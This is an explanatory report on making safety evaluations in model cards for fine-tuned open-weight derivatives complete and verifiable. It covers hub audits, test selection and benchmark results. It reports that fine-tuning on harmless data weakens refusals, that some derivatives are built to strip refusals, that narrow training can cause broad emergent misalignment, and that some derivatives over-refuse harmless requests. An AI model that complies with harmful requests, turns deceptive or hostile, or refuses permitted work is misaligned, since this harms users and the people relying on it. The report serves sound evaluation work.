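# Making safety evaluation disclosure for fine-tuned open models complete and verifiable

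## What a fine-tuned derivative is and what its model card is meant to report

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers, set during training, that determine the model's output for a given input. Anyone can download the weights, run them on their own hardware and change them. Such a model is less open than an open-source one, since most open foundation models (large general-purpose models that others build on) come without their training code and data, as Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*.

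People usually change a model by fine-tuning, which the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as adapting a model after its initial training by training it on additional data. The published model they start from is the base model, and the result is a fine-tuned derivative, or derivative for short. People make derivatives to handle customer service, write in a certain style or use the vocabulary of a trade, and they can fine-tune smaller base models on consumer hardware.

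Developers of chat models commonly train them to refuse harmful requests. Further training changes the weights that produce those refusals, and it can make the model less likely to refuse even when the new training data contain nothing harmful. Test results for the base model are therefore not enough to establish how safe the derivative is. New results belong in the derivative's model card, a document published with the model that describes its use, training, evaluation and limits.

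### Kinds of derivative

In full fine-tuning, training may change every weight, and the publisher uploads a complete new set. An adapter is a small, separate set of numbers that the user loads together with the base model. Training adjusts only these numbers and leaves the base weights fixed. The best-known method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), learns a correction to a table of weights with d rows and k columns. The correction is the product of two thin tables, of sizes d × r and r × k, where r is small. For a 4,096 × 4,096 table and r = 8, the adapter holds 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, about 0.4% as many. An adapter does nothing without its base model, so a test result for an adapter is a result for the two together.

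Two other operations change a model without training it. Quantization rounds the weights to fewer bits, which shrinks a model with 7 billion weights from about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight to about 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them. Neither operation by itself produces a fine-tuned derivative, but people often apply both to derivatives, and either can also change how a model behaves.

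*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) mapped part of the largest model collection and found that quantized copies were common among language models, while adapters were the dominant type of derivative for newer generative models such as Llama 3. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counted downloads instead of models and found that supervised fine-tuning had the largest share of any type of derivation, at 21% of downloads. Continued pretraining, which is further training on large bodies of raw text, accounted for 16%, and quantization for 4%.

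Derivatives can have their own derivatives. Suppose a developer publishes a general chat model called Base-7B. A software firm fine-tunes it on customer-service conversations and publishes Base-7B-Support. A hobbyist who wants to run that model on a laptop then publishes a quantized copy, Base-7B-Support-4bit. These three models form a lineage, or chain of descent. If only the original developer ran safety tests, the hobbyist's users have results for a model two steps removed from the one they are using.

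Real lineages branch, as Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) show in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. They traced the family of one IBM language model, Granite 3.1, and counted 146 descendants over five generations. The model had eighteen direct offspring, five fine-tuned and thirteen quantized. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned, had descendants of their own, and most of the family descended from those two.

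### The hub

A model hub is a website that hosts model weights for download. On the main one, Hugging Face, each model has a repository, which is a folder with a version history. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* explains how users find, upload and download models. Laufer and colleagues counted 1.86 million models on the site in 2025 and called it the largest public repository of machine learning models. Fortune (2026) reported that the count had passed 3 million by September 2026, when the chipmaker NVIDIA agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion. NVIDIA also said that the site had more than 18 million users and that more than 200,000 companies used it.

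Those 3 million models include both originals and derivatives, and cover image, speech and classification models as well as chat models. In early 2025 uploaders were already adding more than 100,000 models a month, or over 3,000 a day. At that rate, software will have to do most of the checking, whatever a hub asks of uploaders.

### What a safety evaluation measures

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety evaluation as a test of whether a model produces harmful content in response to ordinary prompts or adversarial ones, which are written to provoke a failure. Harmful content here ranges from help with crime to false medical advice. One common type of test, the refusal benchmark, consists of requests that a safe model should always refuse.

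The harmful-compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that a model carries out instead of refusing. Fraser and colleagues measured it with SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 requests spread evenly over 44 categories of risk. A second model judged the answers, counting one as compliance if it gave substantial content that directly assisted with the request. They fine-tuned two small open models on two ordinary instruction datasets with the safety-related questions removed. In every combination, the fine-tuned model's rate was substantially higher than the base model's.

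The rate counts each answer as either compliance or refusal, regardless of how harmful the answer is. In one of the team's examples, two derivatives complied with the same hate-speech request, and their answers counted the same even though one was essentially harmless and the other highly toxic. A model that refuses everything would also score a perfect zero, so the rate means little without also measuring how often the model refuses harmless requests.

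### The original model card proposal

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), written mostly by Google researchers, introduced the model card and proposed that every released model come with one. The proposal followed research showing that commercial face-analysis systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women, a problem discovered only after the systems were in use. A model card is one or two pages long and has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations.

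Four of the nine sections cover the evaluation. Under factors, the card's author names the groups, conditions and settings across which performance may differ. Mitchell and colleagues had in mind groups of people, instruments such as cameras, and surroundings such as poor light. They wanted the author to list both the factors that could matter and those tested, and to explain any difference. This may be the most useful prompt on the card for safety, since an honest answer shows which relevant factors were not tested.

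In the metrics section, the author reports what they measured, why they chose that measure over others, where any cut-off lies, and how uncertain the figures are. In the evaluation data section, they name the test sets, explain why they chose them, and describe any preprocessing. The proposal favours public test sets, and sets that include hard cases as well as typical ones. The quantitative analyses section gives the results for each factor and for combinations of factors, with confidence intervals where possible.

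The proposal's worked examples are a smile detector and a toxic-comment scorer, so they need some adapting for a chat model. The four sections might look like this for the imaginary Base-7B-Support.

| Section | Purpose | Entry for the customer-service derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Factors | Conditions that may change the result, tested or not | Could matter: language, type of harmful request, length of conversation, presence of the firm's standing instructions to the model. Tested: language and type of request. Untested: long conversations, for want of a suitable test set. |
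| Metrics | What the author measured, how, and with what uncertainty | Harmful-compliance rate; share of harmless customer questions refused; share of customer questions answered correctly. Automatic judge, five runs at a stated level of randomness, 95% confidence intervals. |
| Evaluation data | Test sets and reasons for choosing them | 440 SORRY-Bench requests in English and in Spanish translation, because anyone can download the model and not every user will be a customer; 1,000 customer questions kept out of the training data. |
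| Quantitative analyses | Results by factor and by combination of factors | Each rate by language, the harmful-compliance rate also by type of request and by both together, for Base-7B-Support and for Base-7B under the same settings. |

The breakdown in the last row is easy to omit, but it shows whether a model's failures are concentrated in a few categories. A harmful-compliance rate of 10% on 440 requests could mean that the model carries out one request in each of the 44 categories, or that it carries out every request in four categories and almost none elsewhere. A firm deciding whether to use the model would want to know which. For this reason, *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) proposes that model cards report compliance separately for each domain, with confidence intervals, instead of one overall safety score.

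The intervals matter because the breakdown leaves few requests in each category. For 44 lapses in 440 requests, a standard 95% interval runs from about 7.5% to 13%, but for five lapses in the ten requests of one category, it runs from about 24% to 76%. An author who wants to make a firm claim about one type of harm needs more requests of that type.

The first version of the toxicity scorer performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and a later version did much better. Mitchell and colleagues concluded from this that each new release needs an updated card. A derivative is also a new release, but someone else makes it, often with less money for testing and less knowledge of how the original developer trained the model.

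### How Hugging Face implements the card

Mitchell later moved to Hugging Face, which adopted the card as its standard documentation. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the card is the README file in a model's repository. Most of it is free text, but it begins with a metadata header, a block of labelled fields that software can read, such as language, licence and training datasets.

One of these fields, `base_model`, names the model the uploader started from. The hub uses it to link the two pages and to let visitors list a model's descendants. The hub also infers the type of relation (fine-tune, adapter, quantized copy or merge), though the uploader can set it by hand. For a merge, the uploader lists two or more models. Some software fills in metadata automatically at upload, but Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* marks the base-model entry as optional. The hub therefore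 shows only declared lineages, and a derivative can pass for an original model if its uploader leaves the field blank.

The template keeps much of the 2018 design. Its evaluation section has headings for testing data, factors, metrics and results. The instructions recommend breaking results down, but note that most people use the section for overall benchmark scores. A separate free-text section, "Societal Impact Assessment", covers safety with questions such as whether the model is safe for children and whether anyone has tested it on depictions of violence. This section is also optional, and Chae and colleagues note that authors often leave the sections on risk underdeveloped.

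Scores can also be recorded in a structured format called Community Evals, which Hugging Face launched in February 2026, according to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026). Each score is stored in a small file in the model's repository and shown on the model's page and the benchmark's leaderboard. Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* lists three required entries: the benchmark, the task within it and the value. Uploaders may leave out the version of the test data, the date, notes on the set-up, a link to logs and a token showing that the test ran on Hugging Face's own computing service. Other users may submit results for a model, which the hub labels as coming from the community, but the scores on model cards often come from the model's own author, according to Hugging Face's *Evaluate documentation*.

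### Complete and verifiable

Improving these cards means making their disclosures both complete and verifiable, which are separate goals. A disclosure is complete when it includes everything relevant that the publisher planned or found. It is verifiable when an outsider can check it, which requires knowing at least which weights were tested, the test requests, the settings and the scoring method.

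A publisher can make a disclosure complete without making it verifiable, and vice versa. Suppose the firm behind Base-7B-Support ran three safety tests and one went badly. If it publishes only the two good results, with full logs and settings, an outsider can repeat those tests and confirm the numbers but will still be misled about how the model performed overall. If it publishes all three results and describes every setting, but withholds the test prompts and the model's answers, the disclosure is complete but readers have to take the results on trust. The firm may have a decent reason to withhold the prompts, since public test prompts tend to end up in training data and then become less useful for testing.

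In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in a system that collects published evaluation results and flags gaps in them. They score completeness as the share of 28 documentation fields that are filled in. Separately, they flag whether a result comes with the minimum settings needed to run it again, and whether the developer or an outside party reported it. They note that a result can include those settings and still lack the context a reader needs to interpret it. Their definition of completeness is narrower than the one above, because an author could fill in all 28 fields for the two good tests and never mention the third.

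When Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, they wrote that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on the integrity of whoever writes it. They doubted that any standard format could soon prevent misleading cards, whether deliberate or not. Of the two goals, completeness is harder for an outsider to check. A reader who can rerun every reported test still cannot detect an unreported one unless the card's author publicly recorded the planned tests beforehand.

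## How to find out what derivative model cards leave out, and why

Missing sections in model cards are easier to find than unreported tests, and researchers have been counting them on Hugging Face since 2022. Their estimates of the share of cards that cover safety range from about 5% to 75%. Most of that variation comes from which cards they read and what they counted as covering safety, so anyone who wants to quote one of these figures or produce a better one needs to check the method first.

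### Drawing the sample

The auditor needs a population and a date, because the hub changes every day. For derivatives, the obvious population is every model whose uploader has declared a base model. Han and Takahashi (2026) used this approach in *Safety Direction Adapter* to find other people's derivatives on which to test a safety patch. In January 2026, they downloaded the card of every text-generation model tagged as a fine-tune or adapter of one of four popular base models with one to two billion parameters. This method misses derivatives whose uploaders left the base-model field blank. Those uploaders probably also write less detailed cards, which would make documentation look better in the sample than it is.

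Sampling the most-downloaded models is simpler and covers what most people use, but the auditor learns little about hobbyists' derivatives because a few large developers dominate the top of the list. Alibaba's Qwen models made up 19% of the 500 most-downloaded models that Chae and colleagues examined.

An auditor can use a random sample of model cards to estimate how often they omit something. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023) randomly sampled 378 of the 21,902 non-empty cards on Hugging Face in July 2022, enough to estimate a share to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. The formula 0.25 × (1.96 / 0.05)² gives 384, and correcting for the finite number of cards lowers this to 378. A 5-point margin is too wide for rare features. Only one card in the sample (0.3%) had a section on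 ethical considerations, so the true share could be between almost zero and about 1.5%. An auditor who expects safety results to be rare should draw a larger sample, ideally a separate one for each base model and type of derivative.

Some accounts also upload far more models than others. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 cards from 6,392 accounts, or about five cards per account. If one company uses the same text for hundreds of models, it can skew the overall result, so it helps to report the share of accounts as well as the share of cards.

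### Deciding what counts as filled

Lang Oreamuno and colleagues sorted each section of a card into one of four outcomes: the heading was missing, it had nothing under it, the text under it belonged elsewhere, or the text fitted. About 52% of cards had a heading for intended use, but 31% of all cards had that heading with nothing under it, so more than half of these headings were empty. For training data, 58% of cards had the heading and 30% of all cards had it with nothing under it.

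*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) used three grades on 100 cards: detailed, mentioned only, and absent. An audit of safety results needs finer grades than either scheme, because text can fit its heading and still be useless to someone deciding whether to run the model. A scale for the imaginary Base-7B-Support might look like this.

| Grade | What the card contains | Example |
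|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing on safety | Training data and licence only |
| 1 | An empty heading or a stray keyword | "Keeps the full capabilities of Base-7B" |
| 2 | A general statement | "May produce harmful content" |
| 3 | A result with too little detail to check | "Refuses 96% of harmful requests" |
| 4 | A result that an outsider could rerun | Harmful-compliance rate of 4% on the 440 SORRY-Bench requests, with the exact weights, settings and judge |

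The auditor should also record whether the author tested the derivative or copied the base model's result. Separately, the auditor should record whether the author made the derivative to reduce refusals, because that changes what a missing result means. Following the links on the card can also help, since some authors keep their documentation in a code repository or a paper.

### Coding the cards and checking the coding

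Coding by hand takes two people, who code the same cards separately and then compare their results. Raw agreement overstates their reliability when the feature is rare. Suppose each coder finds a safety result in 5% of cards. If both picked those cards at random, they would still agree on 90.5% of the sample, nearly always because neither found a result. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the chance agreement from the observed agreement and dividing by one minus the chance agreement. In this example, two coders who agree on 95% of cards have a kappa of only 0.47. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.79 for model cards and settled the remaining differences by discussion.

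Software can cover far more cards. Liang and colleagues searched headings and text for keywords, so that any mention of CO2, for instance, counted as a section on environmental impact. They took the share of sections that received a label, 89.5%, as a sign that the method was reliable, but some of those labels may be wrong.

Keyword searches also match a lot of text that has nothing to do with safety. Chae and colleagues took their safety keywords from a risk framework published by NIST, the US standards agency. Their list has "capabilities" under information security, words beginning with "capabilit" under chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and "synthetic" under obscene and abusive content. A card that mentions a model's reasoning capabilities and synthetic training data therefore matches three risk categories, even if it contains no safety information.

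A language model can take context into account at little cost. Mamirov and colleagues had three language models score the public documentation of 50 AI models by majority vote, for less than $3 in total. Han and Takahashi used one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to answer four yes-or-no questions about whether each card documented the task, the training method, the dataset, and any safety-related intent or measures. They also used this model as one of three judges of chatbot answers, and any two of those judges agreed only 36% to 53% of the time. Reading a card may be easier than judging chatbot answers, but I would not trust a single small model without checking a sample of its answers by hand.

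That sample should include cards marked "no". If the model marks 60 cards "yes" and 460 "no", but one in twenty of the "no" cards should be "yes", the true count is 83, more than a third higher than 60.

### What the audits found

The audits differ even on how many models have a card. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues found one for 40% of models in 2022. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* put the share below 40% in 2025, while Laufer and colleagues found 67% that year. Different counting rules may explain part of the gap. Laufer and colleagues included cards as short as 11 characters, whereas Lang Oreamuno and colleagues discarded empty ones. Derivatives usually have cards. Nearly every model with a declared parent or child has one, though some are only a few characters long.

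Liang and colleagues examined what the cards contained. Their data are from October 2022, when the hub had 74,970 models, so the audit is out of date, but its breakdown by section is still useful. About 43% of the models had a card, and those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

| Section | Filled in, all 32,111 cards | Filled in, 100 most-downloaded models with cards |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
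| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Liang and colleagues found performance figures in only 27% of the evaluation sections, but they had removed tables before analysing the text. The true share is probably higher, since results often appear in tables. The results they did find tended to cover a whole test set, without the breakdown by group that the original model card proposal asked for. Fill rates were rising for the training and environmental impact sections and falling for the others, including evaluation and limitations.

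None of these figures separates derivatives from other models. Laufer and colleagues compared each model with its parent and found that, where both had cards, the parent's was about twice as long, with an average difference of about 5,000 characters. Around 30% of derivatives had cards containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". A short card can still be adequate, since its author may reasonably leave out what readers can find on the parent's page. But the parent's safety results can't stand in for the derivative's, because someone has to produce new results for each derivative.

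Derivative model cards can be wrong even about information that is easy to copy. The licence is a single field, yet Laufer and colleagues found that it differed between parent and child in 15% of 320,065 cases. Most changes were from restrictive licences towards permissive ones. Google's Gemma licence, for example, forbids certain uses and requires anyone who distributes a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. When the licence on a Gemma derivative changed, it most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such terms. Some uploaders who made this change may be breaching the original licence. Auditors should therefore compare filled fields with the parent's card as well as look for blanks.

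Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on 11 January 2026. Of these, 99.6% had a card and 75.2% had what they called safety-specific fields. The safety text was often a general warning that the model might generate harmful content. Such warnings didn't include a test protocol, observed failures, or the conditions under which safety gets worse, so readers could do little with them.

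Han and Takahashi's count is the most relevant here because it covers only derivatives and measures safety disclosure directly. They collected 1,253 derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, and kept the 521 whose cards contained words related to fine-tuning or safety. The judge model found a description of the task in 422 cards, the training method in 436, the dataset in 148, and safety intent or measures in 60.

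Those 60 cards are 11.5% of the screened cards and 4.8% of all the derivatives collected. The lower figure is the better estimate for derivatives as a whole, since a card with none of the screening words is unlikely to discuss safety. The share of screened cards was similar in other families, at 10.6% for Qwen3-1.7B (41 of 388) and 14.0% for the larger Llama-3.1-8B (324 of 2,322), so the gap is not confined to the smallest models.

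### Why the counts disagree

Chae and colleagues' 75% and Han and Takahashi's 5% can both be right because the former searched for keywords in the cards of very popular models, while the latter checked whether the cards of ordinary derivatives documented any safety intent or measures. Mamirov and colleagues found a safety evaluation in about 65% of their 100 cards, but they counted mere mentions and noted that the treatment was often superficial. Liang and colleagues' 15% covers evaluation of any kind, including accuracy.

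None of these teams counted safety results that an outsider could rerun (grade 4 on the scale above). Even on Han and Takahashi's question, a model card could get a yes just by stating good intentions. If their judge model was roughly right, probably no more than 5% of Llama-3.2-1B derivatives have a usable safety result, and I would guess the share is well below that.

Inconsistent headings also make the cards harder to audit. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in their 100 cards, including 97 for usage and 52 for evaluation. Searching for a fixed list of headings will miss some of the information, while searching the full text for keywords will return many irrelevant matches.

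A safety note is also weak evidence that a model is safe. Of the derivatives that Han and Takahashi later tested, one with a note about content safety scored 14 points worse on safety than its base model, while another with no safety note scored 6 points better than its base.

### Why uploaders leave safety results out

The evidence is strongest for the role of training software. Laufer and colleagues found the "automatically generated" wording only in fine-tunes and adapters, not in merges or quantized copies, which suggests that it comes from training programs. Similarly, Liang and colleagues found that two automated training tools, AutoNLP and AutoTrain, had written 542 of the 639 sections on environmental impact. Such programs can fill in the learning rate or the energy used because they already have those numbers, but they have no harmful-compliance rate to report unless someone runs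 a safety test. Still, the "automatically generated" wording appears in only about 30% of derivatives' cards, and nobody has shown that the people who published those cards would have written more without the software.

There is survey evidence on lack of time and skill as obstacles to documentation. For *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) emailed 697 people who had published language models on Hugging Face, and 50 replied. Only 22% said they fully documented more than 80% of their models. When asked what got in the way, 64% said time pressure was always or often a reason, 38% said this of technical complexity, and 28% said it of the lack of a clear standard. The percentages suggest that about 39 people answered this question. Because only 7% of those emailed replied, the sample may also lean towards people who care about documentation.

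The survey asked about documentation in general, so it supports effort as a reason for thin cards more directly than as a reason for missing safety tests. A Hugging Face employee who wrote detailed cards for 42 models as part of Liang and colleagues' study took only about 40 minutes on each. Choosing, running and interpreting safety tests takes more time and knowledge than writing a card, so effort is probably a bigger obstacle for safety results than for the rest of the card.

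Another possible reason is that uploaders assume a derivative inherits its base model's safety. They would often be wrong, since even harmless training data can weaken refusals. I know of no direct evidence that they assume this, and Ajibode and colleagues did not list it among the reasons. They found that 15% of respondents always or often felt documentation was unnecessary for the model in question, and another 41% sometimes did, but they did not find out why. Derivatives' shorter cards would fit an assumption of inherited safety, but they would fit equally well if uploaders simply expected readers to click through to the parent. Liang and colleagues found model card authors warning that a model built on BERT, an older language model, might share BERT's biases. People who reason that way about flaws may do the same about safeguards. For now the explanation is only plausible, but a survey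 could test it with one extra question.

The evidence on whether users reward good documentation is mixed. Chae and colleagues found that popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how much governance language a card contained. The developer's identity predicted this much better, with Meta and Google using many safety words and Qwen few. However, *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied 66,909 models and found that popular ones had longer cards, with a median of 451 words for the top tenth by downloads and 234 for the bottom 80%.

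These findings are compatible because Chae and colleagues compared very popular models with one another and counted safety-related words, whereas Wu and colleagues compared popular models with unpopular ones and measured length. Wu and colleagues also found that the two groups differed little in whether their metadata contained performance results. The link between length and popularity does not establish which causes the other. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) found a similar association and noted that success might lead maintainers to spend more time on their cards.

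Liang and colleagues tested this by adding the 42 new cards, in two batches, to fairly popular models with little or no documentation and comparing their downloads with those of 92 similar models. In the batch of 16, weekly downloads rose by 29% (95% interval 11% to 47%), while the comparison group showed no significant change. In the batch of 26, they rose by 2.2%, about the same as in the comparison group, but the follow-up for that batch overlapped with Thanksgiving, which may have hidden an effect. At best, then, a fuller card attracts some users. The experiment tested whole cards, so it doesn't show whether anyone would choose a model for its safety results. In the survey, 28% of uploaders said that little demand was always or often a reason for incomplete documentation.

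Most uploaders also have no duty to report safety evaluations. Hugging Face makes the safety sections of model cards optional, and Chae and colleagues note that the main European and Californian rules on disclosing safety risks apply mostly to models trained with enormous amounts of computing power. The lack of a requirement does not explain why uploaders choose to leave safety information out.

Some evidence suggests that requiring a format does little when authors do not already want to fill it in. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues examined 321 dataset cards, for which Hugging Face enforced the standard top-level headings. Every card had the headings, but only 9% had any content in the section on considerations for using the data, compared with 68% for the description. Using the name "model card" also made little difference. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) found that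 documentation on Hugging Face contained about as much information as GitHub documentation that never mentioned model cards. Developers who had chosen to adopt model cards on GitHub, and those publishing company models, included evaluation results more systematically.

It is harder to find out whether uploaders leave out unwelcome results. An uploader whose model does badly on a safety test has an obvious motive to omit it, but Ajibode and colleagues did not offer respondents this answer, and people might not have admitted to it anyway. The nearest evidence comes from *Model Hubs and Beyond*, which retested models and concluded that 88% of model authors had overstated their scores. However, almost none of the cards gave details of the evaluation data, so the researchers had to choose their own, and scores can differ for that reason alone. Selective reporting remains plausible, but cards alone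 cannot show whether it happens.

Finally, some people make derivatives specifically to reduce refusals. Han and Takahashi selected 19 derivatives of four base models for close study, and 11 of them had safety notes on their cards. The makers of five of those 11 had set out to reduce or remove refusals, and one of the notes recorded the removal of the base model's default refusals. Han and Takahashi chose the models for variety, so five in 11 is not an estimate for the whole hub, but it does show that a count of safety mentions can include models whose safeguards were deliberately removed. The makers of such models have hardly overlooked safety, and more time or a better template would not necessarily lead them to publish a harmful-compliance rate. Two others among the 19 had been trained on harmful data, and their cards had no safety note.

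## How to choose and run the safety tests a derivative needs

A derivative needs its own safety results, so its uploader has to decide which tests to run and how. Under the safety card template that Chae and colleagues propose, safety results apply only to the exact release that the developer tested, and anyone who fine-tunes or merges that release must run new evaluations.

### Why the base model's results do not carry over

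In an early study, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They used Alpaca and Dolly, two harmless general-purpose instruction datasets. According to Fraser and colleagues' account of the study, both models gave more harmful answers on average after fine-tuning.

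Fraser and colleagues used the same two datasets to test how much such a result depends on chance. They repeated each training run with five random seeds, the numbers that fix arbitrary choices such as the order of the training examples, and tested 150 saved versions of their models on the 440 SORRY-Bench requests. In the most extreme case, a one-billion-parameter Llama model trained for four passes through Dolly carried out 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests, even though the base model, data and settings were the same.

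The team also trained the Llama model on its own answers to the questions in the two datasets. Harmful compliance was much lower than after training on the original answers, so most of the damage seems to come from content that is new to the model rather than from the training process itself. But an uploader can't use this finding to predict how much safety a derivative will lose. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, found that the loss also depends on how the fine-tuning data relate to the base model's safety training data, with differences of up to 10.33 percentage points. Most developers do not publish their safety training data.

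Fine-tuning can make a model safer or less safe. For *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025), Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues fine-tuned four chat models with seven to eight billion parameters on only harmless conversations, producing 235 derivatives. Llama's safety held fairly steady, Qwen's improved a little, Gemma's fell the most, and Mistral's varied most from one derivative to the next. Overall scores often hid drops in safety in individual categories, such as child abuse.

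Han and Takahashi tested other people's published derivatives on 15 benchmarks covering harmful requests, help with cyberattacks, refusal of harmless requests, and general knowledge and reasoning. On harmful requests, the eight models in their small Llama group scored an average of 4.9 points below the official chat version. One of the eight is the raw pretrained model, which came before the chat version. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points. The four models in the small Qwen group showed no average loss.

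These averages hide large differences between models. The table shows the change from the base model, in points, for five of the derivatives. A plus sign always means an improvement.

| Derivative | Harmful requests | Cyberattacks | Accepting harmless requests | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-SFT-DPO (Llama) | −14.2 | −29.9 | −0.8 | −12.5 |
| Vikhr-Instruct (Llama) | +6.2 | +11.6 | −0.5 | −5.4 |
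| code-instruct (Llama) | −3.1 | −2.1 | +12.6 | −12.4 |
| Sushi-Coder (Qwen) | −13.5 | −15.8 | −9.0 | −16.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC (Qwen) | +18.5 | +8.2 | −29.7 | −0.6 |

Vikhr-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B-FC refused more harmful requests than their base models. The two coding models lost 3 and 13 points, so knowing that a derivative is for programming would not have helped much in predicting the size of the drop. The models were hand-picked, so the averages don't describe the whole hub.

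### Narrow training and broad misalignment

Refusal tests measure how a model responds to harmful requests. A separate worry is that training a model on one narrow kind of bad output could make it hostile or deceptive in general. Betley and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 after training OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, and called it emergent misalignment. Their figure of 20% misaligned answers comes from eight questions they selected afterwards for their interesting results, as *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out. On 48 questions Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

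Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. Because any fine-tuning can weaken safety a little, they trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, and counted only the difference between the two. The models completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, and a judge model scored the completions.

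Of the 12 models trained on code, only two became significantly more misaligned with both random seeds, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others did with one seed. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that Dickson (2025) also found little of the effect in open models, with rates well under 1%. But when Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice instead, all 12 became misaligned.

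An uploader who has fine-tuned a small model on ordinary customer-service conversations can therefore give this test low priority. If the training data contain dangerous advice or deliberately faulty work, the uploader should run it whatever the model's size, along with a separate test of truthfulness. Schreiber and Goldstein found broad misalignment or a loss of truthfulness in 15 cases, but both in only five. Saving versions of the model during training also helps. In the insecure-code runs, misalignment appeared late, when the models had learned 93% of the task on average, so an earlier version may be both useful and safe.

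### Choosing the tests

Every chat derivative on a public hub needs testing on a general set of harmful requests, whatever its stated purpose, because anyone can download it. Which other tests it needs depends on its intended use and on what the fine-tuning changed.

| Use or training data | Tests to run |
|---|---|
| Any chat derivative | General harmful requests; harmless requests that look harmful; accuracy on the derivative's own task |
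| Health, law or finance | Harmful requests from that field, including conversations of several turns |
| Programming or security | Requests for help with cyberattacks |
| A language other than English | The same harmful and harmless requests in that language |
| One-word or multiple-choice answers | Harmful requests rewritten in that format; a check that free-form answers still make sense |
| Use of software tools | Tasks in which the model could take a harmful action, as well as describe one |
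| Dangerous advice or insecure code in the training data | Open-ended prompts on harm, deception and power; a truthfulness test |

Medical derivatives show why a general set of safety tests is not enough. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) tests medical safety with three-turn conversations in Japanese. Qwen3-8B scored 5.60, and a medical derivative of it scored 4.50. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 6.40, and its medical derivative scored 4.85. Both derivatives had fallen below 4.0 by the third turn, so a test with single questions would have missed the worst of the problem.

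*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) also compared Qwen3-8B with a medically fine-tuned version, which did worse on every safety measure. But in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), the UltraMedical derivatives were safer than their base models, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe.

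If the budget allows, the uploader should use two general test sets, because the choice of set can change the conclusion. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) tested their derivatives on 1,840 harmful requests from several collections. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model that they had fine-tuned on school maths problems was safer than its base on SORRY-Bench but less safe on BeaverTails-Intent, which they had limited to unambiguously harmful requests.

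Official guidance does not yet settle how to choose and run these tests. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, excludes refusal testing and tests of AI agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft on running benchmarks in general, with comments open until the end of March 2026.

### Testing the base and the derivative under the same settings

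The uploader should rerun the tests on the base model instead of copying its score from the developer's model card. Fraser and colleagues note that published benchmarks have used temperatures from 0.01 to 1.0 (temperature sets how random a model's output is), so a copied score may differ from the derivative's for reasons unrelated to fine-tuning. Both models need the same requests, standing instructions, temperature, length limit, numerical precision and judge. The prompt template marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Each model should be tested with the template its users will have, and the uploader should report any difference between the two.

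The test should use the weights that people will download. An adapter should be tested with the exact version of the base model named on the card. If the uploader also publishes a 4-bit copy, that copy needs its own run.

An easy way to check the test set-up is to compare the base model with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a null test, in which two batches of answers come from one model, so the true difference is zero. If the two batches differ by five points, a five-point gap between the base and the derivative is weak evidence that the models differ.

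### Including over-refusal and capability

Qwen3-1.7B-FC, in the table above, gained 18.5 points on harmful requests but lost 29.7 on accepting harmless ones. All four Qwen derivatives refused more harmless requests than their base model, by 20.1 points on average. Someone who saw only the safety scores would have concluded that fine-tuning had not harmed these models.

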